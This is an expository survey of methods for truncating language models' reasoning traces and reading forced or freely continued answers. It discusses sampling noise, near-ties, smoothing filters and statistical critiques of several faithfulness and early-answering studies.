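# Stable and Changing Answers Under Truncated Reasoning: Distinct Modes or Measurement Noise in Language Models

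## Cutting off a model's reasoning and asking for its answer

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer a question. To study that reasoning, researchers cut the same text off at several points and make the model answer immediately each time. On some questions the answer is the same at every point, while on others it changes one or more times. One explanation is that language models have two modes, one in which the answer settles early and the remaining text doesn't affect it, and another in which the reasoning still changes the answer. Both patterns can also result from chance, near-ties between two answers, or the wording of the request.

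The difference matters for efficiency, since anything a model writes after its answer has settled wastes computing time. It also matters for safety, because people who read a model's reasoning to check its behaviour need to know whether that text contributed to the answer.

### Tokens, temperature and reasoning traces

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Read the Room Before Your Model Generates* (2026) describes the standard procedure. The network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The program then picks one token, usually at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

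A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most probable tokens. At temperature zero, the program always takes the most probable next token, which is known as greedy decoding. As *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, this does not necessarily produce the most probable whole text. Greedy decoding gives the most probable answer when the answer is a single letter, but it may not when a thousand tokens of reasoning come first.

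Two runs that start from identical text can end in different answers because the effects of random token draws accumulate over a long text. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* gives the example of a model with a 3% chance of drawing an implausible token at each step. Over 500 tokens, the model will almost certainly draw at least one, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that token.

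A model's reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text it writes before its final answer. Many models put special markers around the trace, so an experimenter can easily cut it partway through and keep only the part before the cut, called the prefix.

### Forced answers and free continuations

One way to use a prefix of a reasoning trace is to force an answer from it. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, cut each trace after every sentence. At each cut, they add the marker that ends the thinking section and then the start of an answer, such as a template with a blank for the option letter, so the model only has to fill in the blank. The answer trajectory is the sequence of these forced answers, starting with the one the model gives without any reasoning. Each answer is forced on a copy, so the original trace doesn't change.

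The other option is a free continuation, in which the model keeps reasoning from the prefix until it answers on its own. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) cuts a trace, has the model finish it again and checks whether the same answer comes back, which happens more often when the original answer was correct. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) samples many continuations from one prefix and defines the prefix's "stability" as the share that reach the original trace's answer. High stability doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct, since the same paper found models settling on wrong answers very early.

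An invented example shows how forced answers and free continuations differ. A train leaves at 14:50 and arrives at 17:05, with a 20-minute stop on the way. For how many minutes is it moving? Suppose a model writes five sentences of reasoning, and at each cut an experimenter takes one greedy forced answer and ten free continuations.

| Last sentence kept | Forced answer | Free continuations ending in 115 |
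|---|---|---|
| (no reasoning) | 135 | 9 of 10 |
| From 14:50 to 17:05 is 2 hours 15 minutes. | 135 | 9 of 10 |
| That makes 135 minutes. | 135 | 9 of 10 |
| The train stood still for 20 of them. | 115 | 10 of 10 |
| So it moved for 135 − 20 = 115 minutes. | 115 | 10 of 10 |
| Check: 115 + 20 = 135. | 115 | 10 of 10 |

The answer trajectory is 135, 135, 135, 115, 115, 115, so the model's forced answer switches once, at the third sentence. The free continuations point to 115 throughout and hardly change. Both readings are correct, because a forced answer shows what the model answers when its reasoning is cut off, while a free continuation shows the answer it reaches if it keeps reasoning. The last rows would also look stable under almost any theory, since the text already contains the answer by then.

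Let *q* be the probability that a free continuation from the current prefix ends in 115. Every continuation passes through some next sentence, so the average value of *q* after the next sentence, weighted by the probability of each possible sentence, equals *q* now. For example, if *q* is 50% and the next sentence will take it to either 80% or 20%, the two moves must be equally likely. A quantity with this property is called a martingale. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, 2026) proves the property for the probability that a trace will end correct, given a fixed way of continuing. Forced answers don't have to follow this rule, so they can move in a predictable direction, as they do for the train.

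Zhou and colleagues also deliberately made forced answers and free continuations disagree. They took 90 prefixes at which a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, already gave the correct forced answer to a competition maths problem, and inserted a sentence claiming that there had been an error and that the correct answer was some wrong value. Forced answers taken right after that sentence were correct only 32.2% of the time, and 64.4% of them repeated the wrong value. When the model continued freely from the same point, it still ended with the correct answer 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the inserted sentence. This is an extreme case, because a model that has just read "the correct answer should be" some number will tend to repeat that number, so the result doesn't show how often the two measures disagree in ordinary text. But it does mean that a switch in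 forced answers, taken alone, is weak evidence that the reasoning has changed course.

### How many switches chance produces

Suppose the experimenter goes over the train trace again but samples the forced answers at random instead of choosing them greedily. The second pass might give 135, 115, 135, 115, 115, 115, which has three switches instead of one, even though the text is the same. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses the term "prediction noise" for this kind of variation, where one model gives different answers to the same question.

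The simplest model of the noise assumes that the reasoning does nothing at all. A question has two possible answers, and at every prefix the forced answer is the first with probability *p* and the second with probability 1 − *p*. The experimenter draws one answer at each of *n* cuts, each draw independent of the others. Then

- the chance that all *n* answers agree is *p*ⁿ + (1 − *p*)ⁿ;
- the expected number of switches is (*n* − 1) × 2*p*(1 − *p*), because there are *n* − 1 neighbouring pairs and each pair differs with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*).

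If a model's reasoning is cut at 20 points and each answer is drawn independently from the same 90/10 distribution over two answers, all 20 answers agree about 12% of the time, and the expected number of switches is 19 × 0.18, or 3.4. The model would appear to go back and forth between the two answers, although the distribution never changes. With a 99/1 distribution, all 20 agree about 82% of the time and the expected number of switches is below 0.4, so the model would appear to have settled on its answer before it began reasoning. Noise can produce both patterns, so neither identifies an answering mode.

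The share of unbroken trajectories falls from 82% at 99/1 to 36% at 95/5 and 12% at 90/10. In a set of questions split evenly between 99/1 and 90/10, 47% of trajectories would never change and 53% would, and a reader could easily mistake these for two kinds of behaviour. A long run of agreement also leaves the probabilities uncertain. After 20 identical answers, a rival answer could still have a probability of nearly 14% at the usual 95% confidence level.

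Switch counts also depend on how often the experimenter cuts off the reasoning. At 90/10, going from 20 cuts to 40 raises the expected number of switches from 3.4 to 7.0. Zhou and colleagues looked for a similar effect in real traces by counting those that had a correct answer partway through but ended with a wrong one. Among 240 traces, they found 5 such cases when cutting every 1,024 tokens, 5 when cutting every 512 and 7 when cutting every 256. This is the expected direction, but the counts are too small to be reliable.

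A fixed answer distribution does not fit the data in at least one important case. On multiple-choice questions, Datta and colleagues record the option with the highest probability, so no random draw enters the label. If the distribution were fixed, the recorded answer would never switch, but they do find switches. The distribution must have changed between cuts, even if only from 51/49 to 49/51. Assuming a separate draw at each cut also requires caution. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, point out that each longer prefix of a trace contains the shorter ones, so the forced answers share most of their history and tend to go wrong together. Twenty agreeing answers from one trace therefore support the answer much less than agreeing answers from twenty separate traces would.

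### Four accounts of the two patterns

If the distribution does move, at least on some questions, there are several stories about what is going on.

The first account is that there really are two answering modes, stable and switching. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest finding in the literature. It describes a sharp shift, often within a single sentence, from passing guesses to a stable, high-confidence answer. Intermediate levels of confidence are rare in its data. However, a jump within one trace is not enough to show two modes, because it only shows an answer going from unsettled to settled. The account also requires that the answers to some questions be settled from the start, with a real gap between those questions and the rest.

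Stable and changing answers could both come from a single process whose answer probabilities shift as the reasoning goes on, a little on some questions and a lot on others. Stable and switching trajectories would then be the ends of a continuum rather than distinct modes. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) takes this view and estimates the distribution directly, by cutting the reasoning every 16 tokens and sampling 16 free continuations from each cut, for sixteen models on four sets of questions. On every measure in the paper, traces from the same model on the same task varied more than the averages for different models or tasks did. The paper also names two cases in which a single answer misleads. A "stochastic miss" is a trace that ended wrong although the correct answer was the most probable one at its last prefix, and a "fragile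 success" is a trace that ended right although the correct answer was not the most probable one there.

One of their measures helps distinguish jumps from drift. To compute it, they add up how much the distribution changes at each step, square the total, and divide by the number of steps times the sum of the squared changes. The result is 1 for ten equal changes and 0.1 for a single jump among ten steps. But estimates from 16 continuations are noisy. Two such estimates of the same 90/10 distribution differ by about eight percentage points on average, so noise alone adds a little movement at every step and makes a sudden change look more gradual than it was.

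Asking for an answer can also create the answer that is recorded, which is known as an elicitation effect. Mo and colleagues argue that many early forced answers are placeholders, which a model gives only because it has to answer. These placeholders look like a settled answer when they repeat, and like switching when they vary with small changes in the text. When Zhou and colleagues left out the string that forces an answer, 69% of 160 truncated traces gave no answer, so most of those prefixes arguably had no answer to read until the model was asked for one. Some models continue calculating even when asked for an answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) excludes such cases from its data because the calculation after the cut could have produced the answer.

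The last account puts everything down to differences between questions. Easy questions have lopsided answer distributions and look stable, hard ones have close contests and look as if they switch, and talk of modes adds nothing once one knows which question is which. The size of the differences between tasks makes this plausible. With the model Qwen3-4B, Datta and colleagues found that the forced answer never changed in 97.7% of cases when the task was to pick a software tool from a list, and in only 19.4% when it was to give a number. (Difficulty is not the only thing that differs there, since a number is a far more open choice than a tool from a short list.)

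Difficulty can also distort averages taken over many traces. Zhou and colleagues followed 367 maths problems and found that, between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, the accuracy of forced answers rose by 8.5 points in the traces that kept going. But average accuracy among the traces still running at each point fell by 8.3 points, because easier questions had finished, mostly correctly, and dropped out. The falling average makes it look as if long reasoning spoils answers, and a plot of answer changes against position in the trace could mislead in the same way.

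Difficulty probably doesn't fully explain how early a model settles on its answer, though. Scalena and colleagues ran three models on the same four sets of questions. One, gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, often reached its final answer after 13 to 23% of the trace, and another, gpt-oss-20b, after 43 to 68%. They conclude that the model family matters more than difficulty for how much of the trace comes after the answer has settled.

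### What would tell the accounts apart

In principle, five changes to the experiment can distinguish these accounts. The table shows what each account predicts if it alone is true, but several could be true at once.

| Change to the experiment | Two answering modes | One drifting distribution | Elicitation effects | Differences between questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample more answers at each prefix | Curves are flat or jump at a change point, with few cases in between | Slopes of every steepness, with no gap between groups | Forced answers and free continuations converge on different distributions | Each question has its own steady curve; the groups merge among equally hard questions |
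| Decode forced answers greedily | Lasting switches remain | Switches remain only where the top answer changes, so they cluster at near-ties | Placeholders repeat and look more stable | Fewer switches everywhere; hard questions keep most of them |
| Reword the request | Settled answers stay, and the switch stays in the same place | Only near-ties change | Answers change even in stable stretches | Hard questions react and easy ones do not |
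| Restart from the same prefix, with random sampling | Wide disagreement before the answer settles, near-total agreement after | Agreement rises by degrees | Free continuations abandon the forced answer | Agreement depends on the question and is similar in fresh traces of it |
| Read the activations | Distinct settled and unsettled states, common to many questions | A graded signal that follows the answer probabilities | No trace of the forced answer until the request arrives | A signal of difficulty, useless for comparing traces of one question |

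Drawing more samples reduces noise. If the true split between two answers is 60/40, the less likely answer still leads in about 14% of sets of 16 samples and ties in another 14%, so even the most frequent answer can appear to switch when the split hasn't changed. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) confirms that this kind of error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. At an even split, the standard error is 12.5 percentage points with 16 samples and 2.5 with 400. But more samples don't remove an elicitation effect, because they only measure more precisely the answers that the request produces.

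Greedy decoding takes less compute and removes every switch under a fixed distribution, but it can hide large shifts in the distribution while registering small ones. Suppose the leading answer's probability falls from 95% to 60% on one question and from 52% to 48% on another. The greedy answer changes only on the second question, even though the distribution moved much further on the first. Greedy forced answers therefore divide a continuum into stable and switching groups, and the division depends more on which questions passed through a near-tie than on how much the reasoning shifted the distribution.

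Restarting a truncated trace cannot show whether the answer had settled if both the original trace and the restart use greedy decoding. Greedy decoding is deterministic, so the model must reproduce the rest of the trace word for word, including the answer. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) call such tests tautological. They instead read the probabilities of the possible answers directly at each point, which avoids both the tautology and the randomness of sampling. They acknowledge that these probabilities still depend on which phrasings of "yes" and "no" are scored.

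Activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text, seem to offer a way to study a model's answer without asking for it. Scalena and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both trained small readout models on activations and recovered information about the coming answer. This result fits a single drifting process as well as it fits two modes, because a drifting process would also have to represent its answer probabilities somewhere in the network. Better evidence for modes would come from prefixes that share the same answer distribution, say 90/10, both when the answer is forced and when the model continues freely. If the activations could still be used to predict at which of those prefixes further reasoning was about to change the answer, "mode" would refer to something beyond the probabilities themselves.

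## Counting answer changes along a single reasoning trace

The practice of forcing answers from truncated reasoning goes back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), in which Lanham, Chen and colleagues studied whether a model's written reasoning explains its answer. They call reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model really arrived at the answer. Reasoning can be unfaithful because it is post-hoc, meaning that the model wrote it when the conclusion was already certain. Their early-answering test checks for this by cutting the trace short. If the model gives the same answer without the remaining sentences, they infer that it had reached its conclusion before writing them.

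### The early-answering test

Lanham and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter chat model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions covering subjects such as school science, algebra and logic. For each question, they sampled 100 reasoning traces at temperature 0.8. The traces averaged four sentences, which is short by current standards. The researchers cut each trace before the first sentence and after every sentence, asked the model for the single most likely answer, and read its probability for each option letter. Then they counted how often the answer at each cut matched the answer after the full trace.

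The results varied widely between tasks. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems. Lanham and colleagues summarized all the cuts in one number, the "area over the curve", which is roughly the average share of cuts at which the answer differs from the final one. It was 0.44 for AQuA, 0.26 for LogiQA (logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam) and 0.12 or less for the other six tasks.

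Reasoning raised accuracy on AQuA from 28% to 43%, but on LogiQA only from 42% to 43%, even though it changed many LogiQA answers. Lanham and colleagues suggest that reasoning may be faithful even when it doesn't improve accuracy. But if many answers change and accuracy hardly moves, about as many must go from right to wrong as from wrong to right. The same result would appear if the model were nearly tied between answers on many questions, since almost any added text would tip some toward the right answer and others away from it.

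They also tried inserting a mistake into one sentence and letting the model continue reasoning from there, which is closer to a free continuation. The tasks ranked in almost the same order, with higher values throughout (0.52 for AQuA and 0.07 for the easiest science questions, compared with 0.44 and 0.02). It's hard to know how much of the increase the mistakes caused, because the model samples the rest of its reasoning afresh and would sometimes reach a different answer even without an inserted mistake.

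The test's main weakness for studying answering modes is that it averages over traces without following individual ones. An area of 0.12 could mean that 12% of traces disagree with their final answer until the very end and the rest never do, which would look like two modes, or equally that every trace disagrees at about one cut in eight. Short traces make this worse because they have few informative cuts. Lanham and colleagues note that the model almost always states its answer in the last steps, so a four-sentence trace has perhaps three cuts at which the answer could be informative.

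They write that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, but that nobody can check this without independent access to the model's internal process. Their results also suggest a simpler explanation for unchanged answers, which seem to come largely from questions the model can already answer without writing anything down. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter one did. On addition problems, answers changed less often when the sums were easier or the model was larger.

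*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found in experiments that a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning mostly on questions where it strongly favours one answer from the start. This supports a version of the account based on differences between questions, which predicts this pattern without assuming separate modes.

A model can also repeat an answer because it favors that answer's letter. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) points out that the correct option is always A in TruthfulQA, one of the eight datasets Lanham and colleagues used. The paper therefore divides the rate of unchanged answers by how often the model, answering without reasoning, picks the same letter again when the options are reordered. This corrects for one elicitation effect but not for sampling noise.

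Liu and Wang (2025), in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, used the idea to save computing time by looking for the least reasoning a model needs before its answer stops changing. They reported that on maths tasks models typically converge on their final answer after 60% of the reasoning steps. One of their methods stops the model when its successive answers agree, although answers can also agree before the model has done the necessary work. On factual questions from NaturalQuestions, this method used over 40% fewer tokens and improved accuracy. The 60% figure was still in the abstract of the September 2025 preprint revision, but it is not in the abstract of the November conference version.

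An average convergence point is weak evidence that answers settle at that point. Suppose an experimenter samples 50 answers along a trace, and the model has a constant 96% chance of giving one answer and 4% of giving another. The final unbroken run of identical answers will begin, on average, 58% of the way through. Nothing has converged, because the probabilities never change and the run starts wherever the last stray draw happens to fall. This explanation doesn't apply to greedy answers, which aren't sampled.

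### Scores that rest on one draw

Some later work reduces early answering to one comparison per trace. Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, asks a model to solve a maths word problem step by step, then asks again for only the number. The reasoning scores 1, meaning faithful, if the two answers differ and 0 if they agree. On 100 problems, with one trace each, GPT-5.2 averaged 0.54, DeepSeek-v3.2 0.44, Claude Opus 4.5 0.27 and Gemini-3-flash 0.26.

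Random sampling alone can raise the score. If reasoning has no effect and both answers are random draws from the same 70/30 distribution, they differ 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time, which gives a score of 0.42. Mehta's setup reduces this problem somewhat because he takes the number-only answer at temperature zero and samples only the reasoned one, at 0.7. The number-only answer is then always the more likely of the two, and the sampled answer differs from it 30% of the time. Even so, a model whose reasoning had no effect and whose answers split 70/30 on every question would score 0.30, which is higher than Claude or Gemini scored.

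Accuracy can sometimes rule this out. DeepSeek's reasoned answers were correct on 98 of the 100 problems and differed from its number-only answers on 44. At most two of those 44 reasoned answers were wrong, so the number-only answer was wrong on at least 42 problems. The reasoning, or at least the permission to write some, made a real difference on those problems. Gemini had 81% accuracy and a score of 0.26, so the same calculation guarantees only 7 such problems.

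Mehta's most striking result is probably an artefact. He also sampled 5 and 20 traces per problem and averaged their scores. Claude's average rose from 0.27 with one trace to 0.89 with five, then fell to 0.66 with twenty. He suggests that Claude "overthinks" when it has to produce several reasoning paths. But each path is a separate run, unaffected by how many others are sampled, so the average score per path should stay about the same.

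The numbers are also hard to reconcile. With one trace, Claude's two answers agreed on 73% of problems and the reasoned answer was correct on 78%, so the number-only answer must have been correct on at least 51%. With five traces, 89% of paths disagreed with the number-only answer, yet the majority vote was correct 74% of the time. These results are compatible only if many of the number-only answers changed between the two conditions, although they were supposed to be deterministic, or if the answer-extraction software misread them. The reported uncertainty is also too small. For 54 differing answers out of 100, a 95% interval should run from about 0.44 to 0.64, but Mehta gives 0.50 to 0.58.

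*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) measures how misleading a single attempt can be. It examines problems that a model first answered wrongly and then appeared to change its answer to because of a hint. When a Llama model retried these problems without the hint at temperature 0.7, it solved 59% of them, so many of the apparent flips could have happened without the hint. The paper then keeps only the problems that the model fails on two fresh attempts, which leaves 47 of 185 for Llama and 20 of 70 for a Qwen model.

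Llama failed 25% of the 185 problems twice, but it should have failed only about 17% twice if every problem had the same 41% chance of failure. The set is therefore a mixture of problems the model can't solve and problems it happened to get wrong, and an experimenter can't distinguish the two from a single attempt.

A changed answer doesn't prove that the reasoning was good either. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) distinguishes post-hoc reasoning from what it calls spurious reasoning chains, where the steps look coherent but have gaps or contradictions and no real causal link to the question or the answer. Such text can still change the answer when two options are almost equally likely, and a score that increases with every change would count it as faithful.

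One remedy is to measure how far the probability moves. *LIFT* (Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) uses a score called truncation faithfulness, which is the natural logarithm of the final answer's probability after the full trace minus the natural logarithm of its probability after the prefix. Unlike a greedy answer, this score gives large shifts more weight than small ones at a near-tie. For example, a rise from 60% to 95% scores 0.46, while a rise from 48% to 52% scores 0.08. The score also involves no random sampling once the trace is fixed.

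On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, three models trained only for accuracy averaged between 2.54 and 3.95, so cutting the reasoning typically made the final answer 13 to 52 times less likely. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions, the averages were between 0.15 and 0.21, or a factor of about 1.2. An example from the paper helps explain the gap. The model was asked whether it would be unusual to play happy hardcore, a kind of dance music, at a funeral, and the question included the information that funerals are sombre and don't usually involve dancing. The reasoning had nothing to add to this, and when Swaroop and colleagues replaced any one of the model's four reasoning steps and let it continue, the probability of its answer stayed the same to eleven digits.

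The score can differ greatly between two prefixes even when the model would almost never give the final answer after either one. A 1% chance and a 0.01% chance of that answer differ by 4.6 points, more than any of the GSM8K averages above. The score also can't detect a switch between two other answers, because it tracks only the final one. The results still bear on the rival accounts, because truncation faithfulness rose on every set of questions after Swaroop and colleagues fine-tuned the models to depend more on their reasoning. For Mistral-7B on StrategyQA, for instance, it rose from 0.21 to 0.64. The questions were the same, so whether an answer changes can't depend on the question alone.

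### Following the answer sentence by sentence

Datta and colleagues keep the full sequence of answers along each trace, so theirs is the most direct attempt to count switches. They tested four Qwen3 models and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, 500 maths problems with a numeric answer, 1,000 questions that required writing a search query, and 1,000 requests that required picking a tool. They conclude that models often decide early and that much of the later text is explanation.

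Their main measure is the index of the last switch. If the forced answers are A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ, this is the largest *i* for which Aᵢ differs from Aᵢ₊₁, or −1 if the answer never changes. Everything the model writes after the last switch counts as potentially wasted.

They found many brief changes, which they call transient flips: the answer departs from its previous value for at most three steps and then returns. Datta and colleagues consider such reversals "unlikely to correspond to changes in the model's final decision". To remove them they use a filter called hold-for-*k* smoothing, which accepts a new answer only after it has appeared *k* times in a row and until then repeats the old one. Here is an invented trajectory for the train question, with *k* = 3:

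| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw answer | 135 | 135 | 135 | 115 | 135 | 115 | 115 | 115 | 115 |
| Smoothed answer | 135 | 135 | 135 | 135 | 135 | 135 | 135 | 115 | 115 |

The raw trajectory has three switches and the smoothed one has only one, which comes two steps late because the filter registers a switch only after it is confirmed. The paper's formula gives two transient flips, since the return to 135 at step 4 also counts as a brief departure from 115.

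The results for the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, show how much depends on the filter:

| Task | Traces with no switch (raw / smoothed) | Switches per trace (raw / smoothed) | Tokens after the last switch (raw / smoothed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 58.6% / 67.0% | 3.59 / 0.61 | 555 / 867 |
| Numeric answer | 19.4% / 23.5% | 7.15 / 1.64 | 847 / 1,193 |
| Search query | 53.5% / 63.0% | 0.85 / 0.41 | 148 / 107 |
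| Tool selection | 97.7% / 98.8% | 0.21 / 0.02 | 647 / 856 |

In their summary, Datta and colleagues report that this model changes its answer in only 32% of queries and writes 760 more tokens after the last switch. Both figures appear to come from the smoothed trajectories. The four token counts average 756 after smoothing and 549 before. The share of traces with a switch, weighted by the number of questions, is 31% after smoothing and 37% before.

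The token average is also less reliable than it appears, because it seems to include only traces that switched at least once. If it included every trace, the share of text after the last switch would be close to 100% for tool selection, but the paper gives 41%. After smoothing, only about 12 of the 1,000 tool-selection traces contain a switch, yet they account for a quarter of the headline average.

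If switches happened at random positions, an average of half the trace would follow a single switch, and a third would follow the last of two. Smoothed multiple-choice traces that switch at all do so 1.8 times on average, and 43% of their text comes after the last switch, which is roughly what random timing would give. For numeric answers, traces that switch do so 2.1 times on average, and 52% of their text comes after the last switch, which suggests some clustering towards the start. The large group of multiple-choice traces that never switch is better evidence for early decisions.

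Of the multiple-choice traces, 58.6% never switch answers, which is too many for a single level of noise. If every trace had the same chance of switching at each step, an average of 3.59 switches would leave about 3% without one. The traces that do switch average nearly nine switches each. This split is consistent with two modes, but questions with different, fixed answer distributions would produce the same pattern if the answers were sampled, and so would questions that differ in how close they are to a tie.

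### What smoothing lets through

Hold-for-*k* smoothing assumes that short flips are noise and long ones are genuine, but both assumptions can be wrong. A model may seriously consider a rival answer for one sentence and reject it in the next, and the filter will delete that flip. If *k* is 3, the filter will also delete a real change of answer in the last two sentences of a trace, because the trace ends before a third answer can agree.

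The other half fails because random draws produce long runs too. Take a distribution that stays at 70/30 and sample one answer at each of 50 steps. A run of three or more minority answers can begin at the first step, with probability 0.3³, or at any of the 47 later steps that leave room for it, with probability 0.7 × 0.3³ each. The expected number of such runs is

0.027 + 47 × 0.0189 ≈ 0.92.

So a typical trace of pure noise contains about one minority run that passes a *k* = 3 filter. Most of these runs produce two smoothed switches, one into the minority answer and one back. About 38% of such traces have no minority run that passes. Smoothing would therefore split traces produced by the same noise process into a group that looks settled and a group that seems to change answer for a sustained period.

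A stricter filter helps only when one answer is well ahead, so it works worst on near-ties, where it is most needed. With *k* = 5, the expected number of surviving minority runs falls to 0.08 for a 70/30 split. For an even split, the expected number of runs of five or more is still about 0.73 for each answer.

Datta and colleagues set *k* to 3 when they count transient flips, but their smoothing formula doesn't give it a value. If they also used 3 for smoothing, the two definitions overlap, because a departure of exactly three steps is both a transient flip and long enough to pass the smoothing filter.

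The choice of *k* also affects a rough test of whether independent draws could explain the counts. With two answers and *k* = 3, independent draws produce at least seven raw switches for every smoothed one. The ratio is seven at a 50/50 split and about 12 at 70/30. Qwen3-4B's ratios are 5.9 for multiple choice and 4.4 for numeric answers, so its answers persist longer than they would under independent draws. If *k* was 2, the minimum is three, and the test can't rule out independent draws for either answer type.

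A new answer that persists across neighbouring prefixes doesn't show that the model has revised its answer, because those prefixes share nearly all their text. If the probabilities of two answers drift from 51/49 to 49/51 and stay there for ten sentences, the change would pass any reasonable persistence filter.

### Random draws, near-ties and revisions

Datta and colleagues report using a temperature of 0.6 for both the reasoning traces and the forced answers. On multiple-choice and numeric questions, they record the most probable option or token as the forced answer, so temperature doesn't make that answer random. It changes how far apart the probabilities are but not their order. For example, a setting of 0.6 turns a 70/30 split into about 80/20. On these two tasks, all the randomness in the labels comes from the trace.

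For search queries, the model instead writes out the whole query with sampling switched on. Datta and colleagues treat two queries as the same answer if their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their meaning) have a similarity of at least 0.9. The similarity between two paraphrases of one query can be above or below that threshold, so this task should contain the most of the brief noise that smoothing removes.

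Sampling noise seems to account for most of gpt-oss-20b's switches on search traces. At the model's high reasoning setting, smoothing reduced the switches per search trace from 0.55 to 0.03 and raised the share of traces without a switch from 74.7% to 97.3%. On multiple choice, where the label isn't randomly sampled, that share rose only from 56.1% to 63.6%. The noise explanation fits Qwen3-4B less well, since about half of its search-query switches remained after smoothing. Some of those may be real changes of plan.

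Numeric labels can hide switches. The researchers chose problems whose correct answer is a single token, but an intermediate wrong answer may be longer, and they record only its first token. If a model's vocabulary splits numbers into digits, a change from 17 to 19 doesn't register because both start with 1.

That leaves near-ties and real revisions as explanations for the multiple-choice and numeric flips, and accuracy helps to separate them. Datta and colleagues report that stopping Qwen3-4B before it writes any reasoning lowers accuracy by 14.6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and by 60.3 on numeric ones, though the numeric test set was small (apparently 78 questions). If the forced-answer distribution never changed, accuracy would be the same at every cut.

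These losses set a minimum for the number of real changes. For accuracy to rise by 60 points, at least 60% of numeric traces must start with a wrong forced answer and end with a right one. About 81% of numeric traces contain a switch, so most of those with a switch go from wrong to right. On multiple choice, the minimum is about 15% of traces, and 41% contain a switch. The other 26% could involve any kind of change, including from right to wrong, between two wrong options, or away from the starting answer and back.

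As the train example showed, an improvement in the forced answer doesn't prove that the model revised an earlier conclusion. This inference is especially unreliable for numeric answers, since much of the rise in accuracy may come from computed results replacing placeholders.

Harder questions do not necessarily produce more answer switching. Datta and colleagues ran the same analysis on Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions from many fields), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and the 2026 AIME, a school maths competition. Accuracy was 5.2%, 56.1% and 72.7% respectively, and the share of trajectories that never switched was 39.2%, 35.5% and 27.2%. If difficulty drove switching, Humanity's Last Exam should have had the smallest share of unchanged trajectories, but it had the largest. The AIME figure is coarse because the competition has only 30 problems a year. Still, a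 model can evidently keep the same wrong answer from start to finish. Switching seems to depend on how strongly the model favours an answer at the outset, whether or not that answer is correct.

On these benchmarks, the answer changes an average of 11 to 14 times in the raw trajectories and 1.3 to 2.1 times in the smoothed ones. Independent draws from an even split could just barely produce this ratio of about seven or eight to one, so the persistence that was evidence against pure noise on the easier tasks is missing here.

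Datta and colleagues record the model's score for every option at every cut on multiple-choice questions, so they could check the leading option's margin before and after each switch. If most switches occur when two options are within a few percentage points of each other, the traces with frequent answer changes mainly reflect near-ties. If the scores typically go from 90/10 to 10/90 between one sentence and the next, the reasoning has clearly changed the forced answer, and it would be worth testing whether free continuations from the same two prefixes also shift.

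## Sampling hundreds of continuations from every point

To find out whether the reasoning has changed the answer a model will eventually reach, an experimenter can sample many free continuations from each prefix and count how many end in each answer. This takes a lot of compute, because the model has to finish its reasoning dozens or hundreds of times at every cut. The counts estimate the whole answer distribution for free continuations, and the experimenter can predict the error of that estimate with elementary statistics.

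### Forking Paths Analysis

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, developed a method for this that they call Forking Paths Analysis. They wanted to know whether a model's answer can depend on a single token, and they tested GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on seven kinds of task. The analysis of one question has four steps:

1. The model reasons through the question once with greedy decoding. This trace is the base path.
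2. At each token of the base path, the researchers list the tokens the model could have written there. They keep up to ten, each with a probability of at least 5%.
3. The model writes 30 continuations after each of those tokens, and a second model extracts the final answer from each continuation.
4. The researchers average the answers at that position, weighting each token's continuations by the probability of the token.

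Suppose a trace for the train question has reached "From 14:50 to 17:05 is", and the next token is "2" with probability 80% or "3" with probability 20%. If 27 of 30 continuations after "2" end in 115, and 3 of 30 after "3" end in 115, the estimated probability of 115 is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. The network computes the 80% and 20% exactly, so only the two counts contain sampling noise.

The paper's formula also weights each continuation by its own probability. This would be correct in a sum over every possible continuation, but a random sample already contains more of the probable ones, so the formula counts their probability twice. The effect is large for long continuations. If the tokens in one 100-token continuation have a typical probability of 80% and those in another 75%, the first continuation gets about 600 times as much weight. If the researchers applied the formula literally,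 their 30 continuations gave them much less information than 30 equally weighted ones would have.

A striking example in the paper comes from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. For this question, the model first had to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The correct answer is Robin Tunney, which was the most common answer among the continuations until token 34. At token 34, the base path named Mia Sara, who was born on 19 June of a different year, and the distribution of answers collapsed to Mia Sara. Continuations in which the model wrote "Robin" at that position had a completely different distribution.

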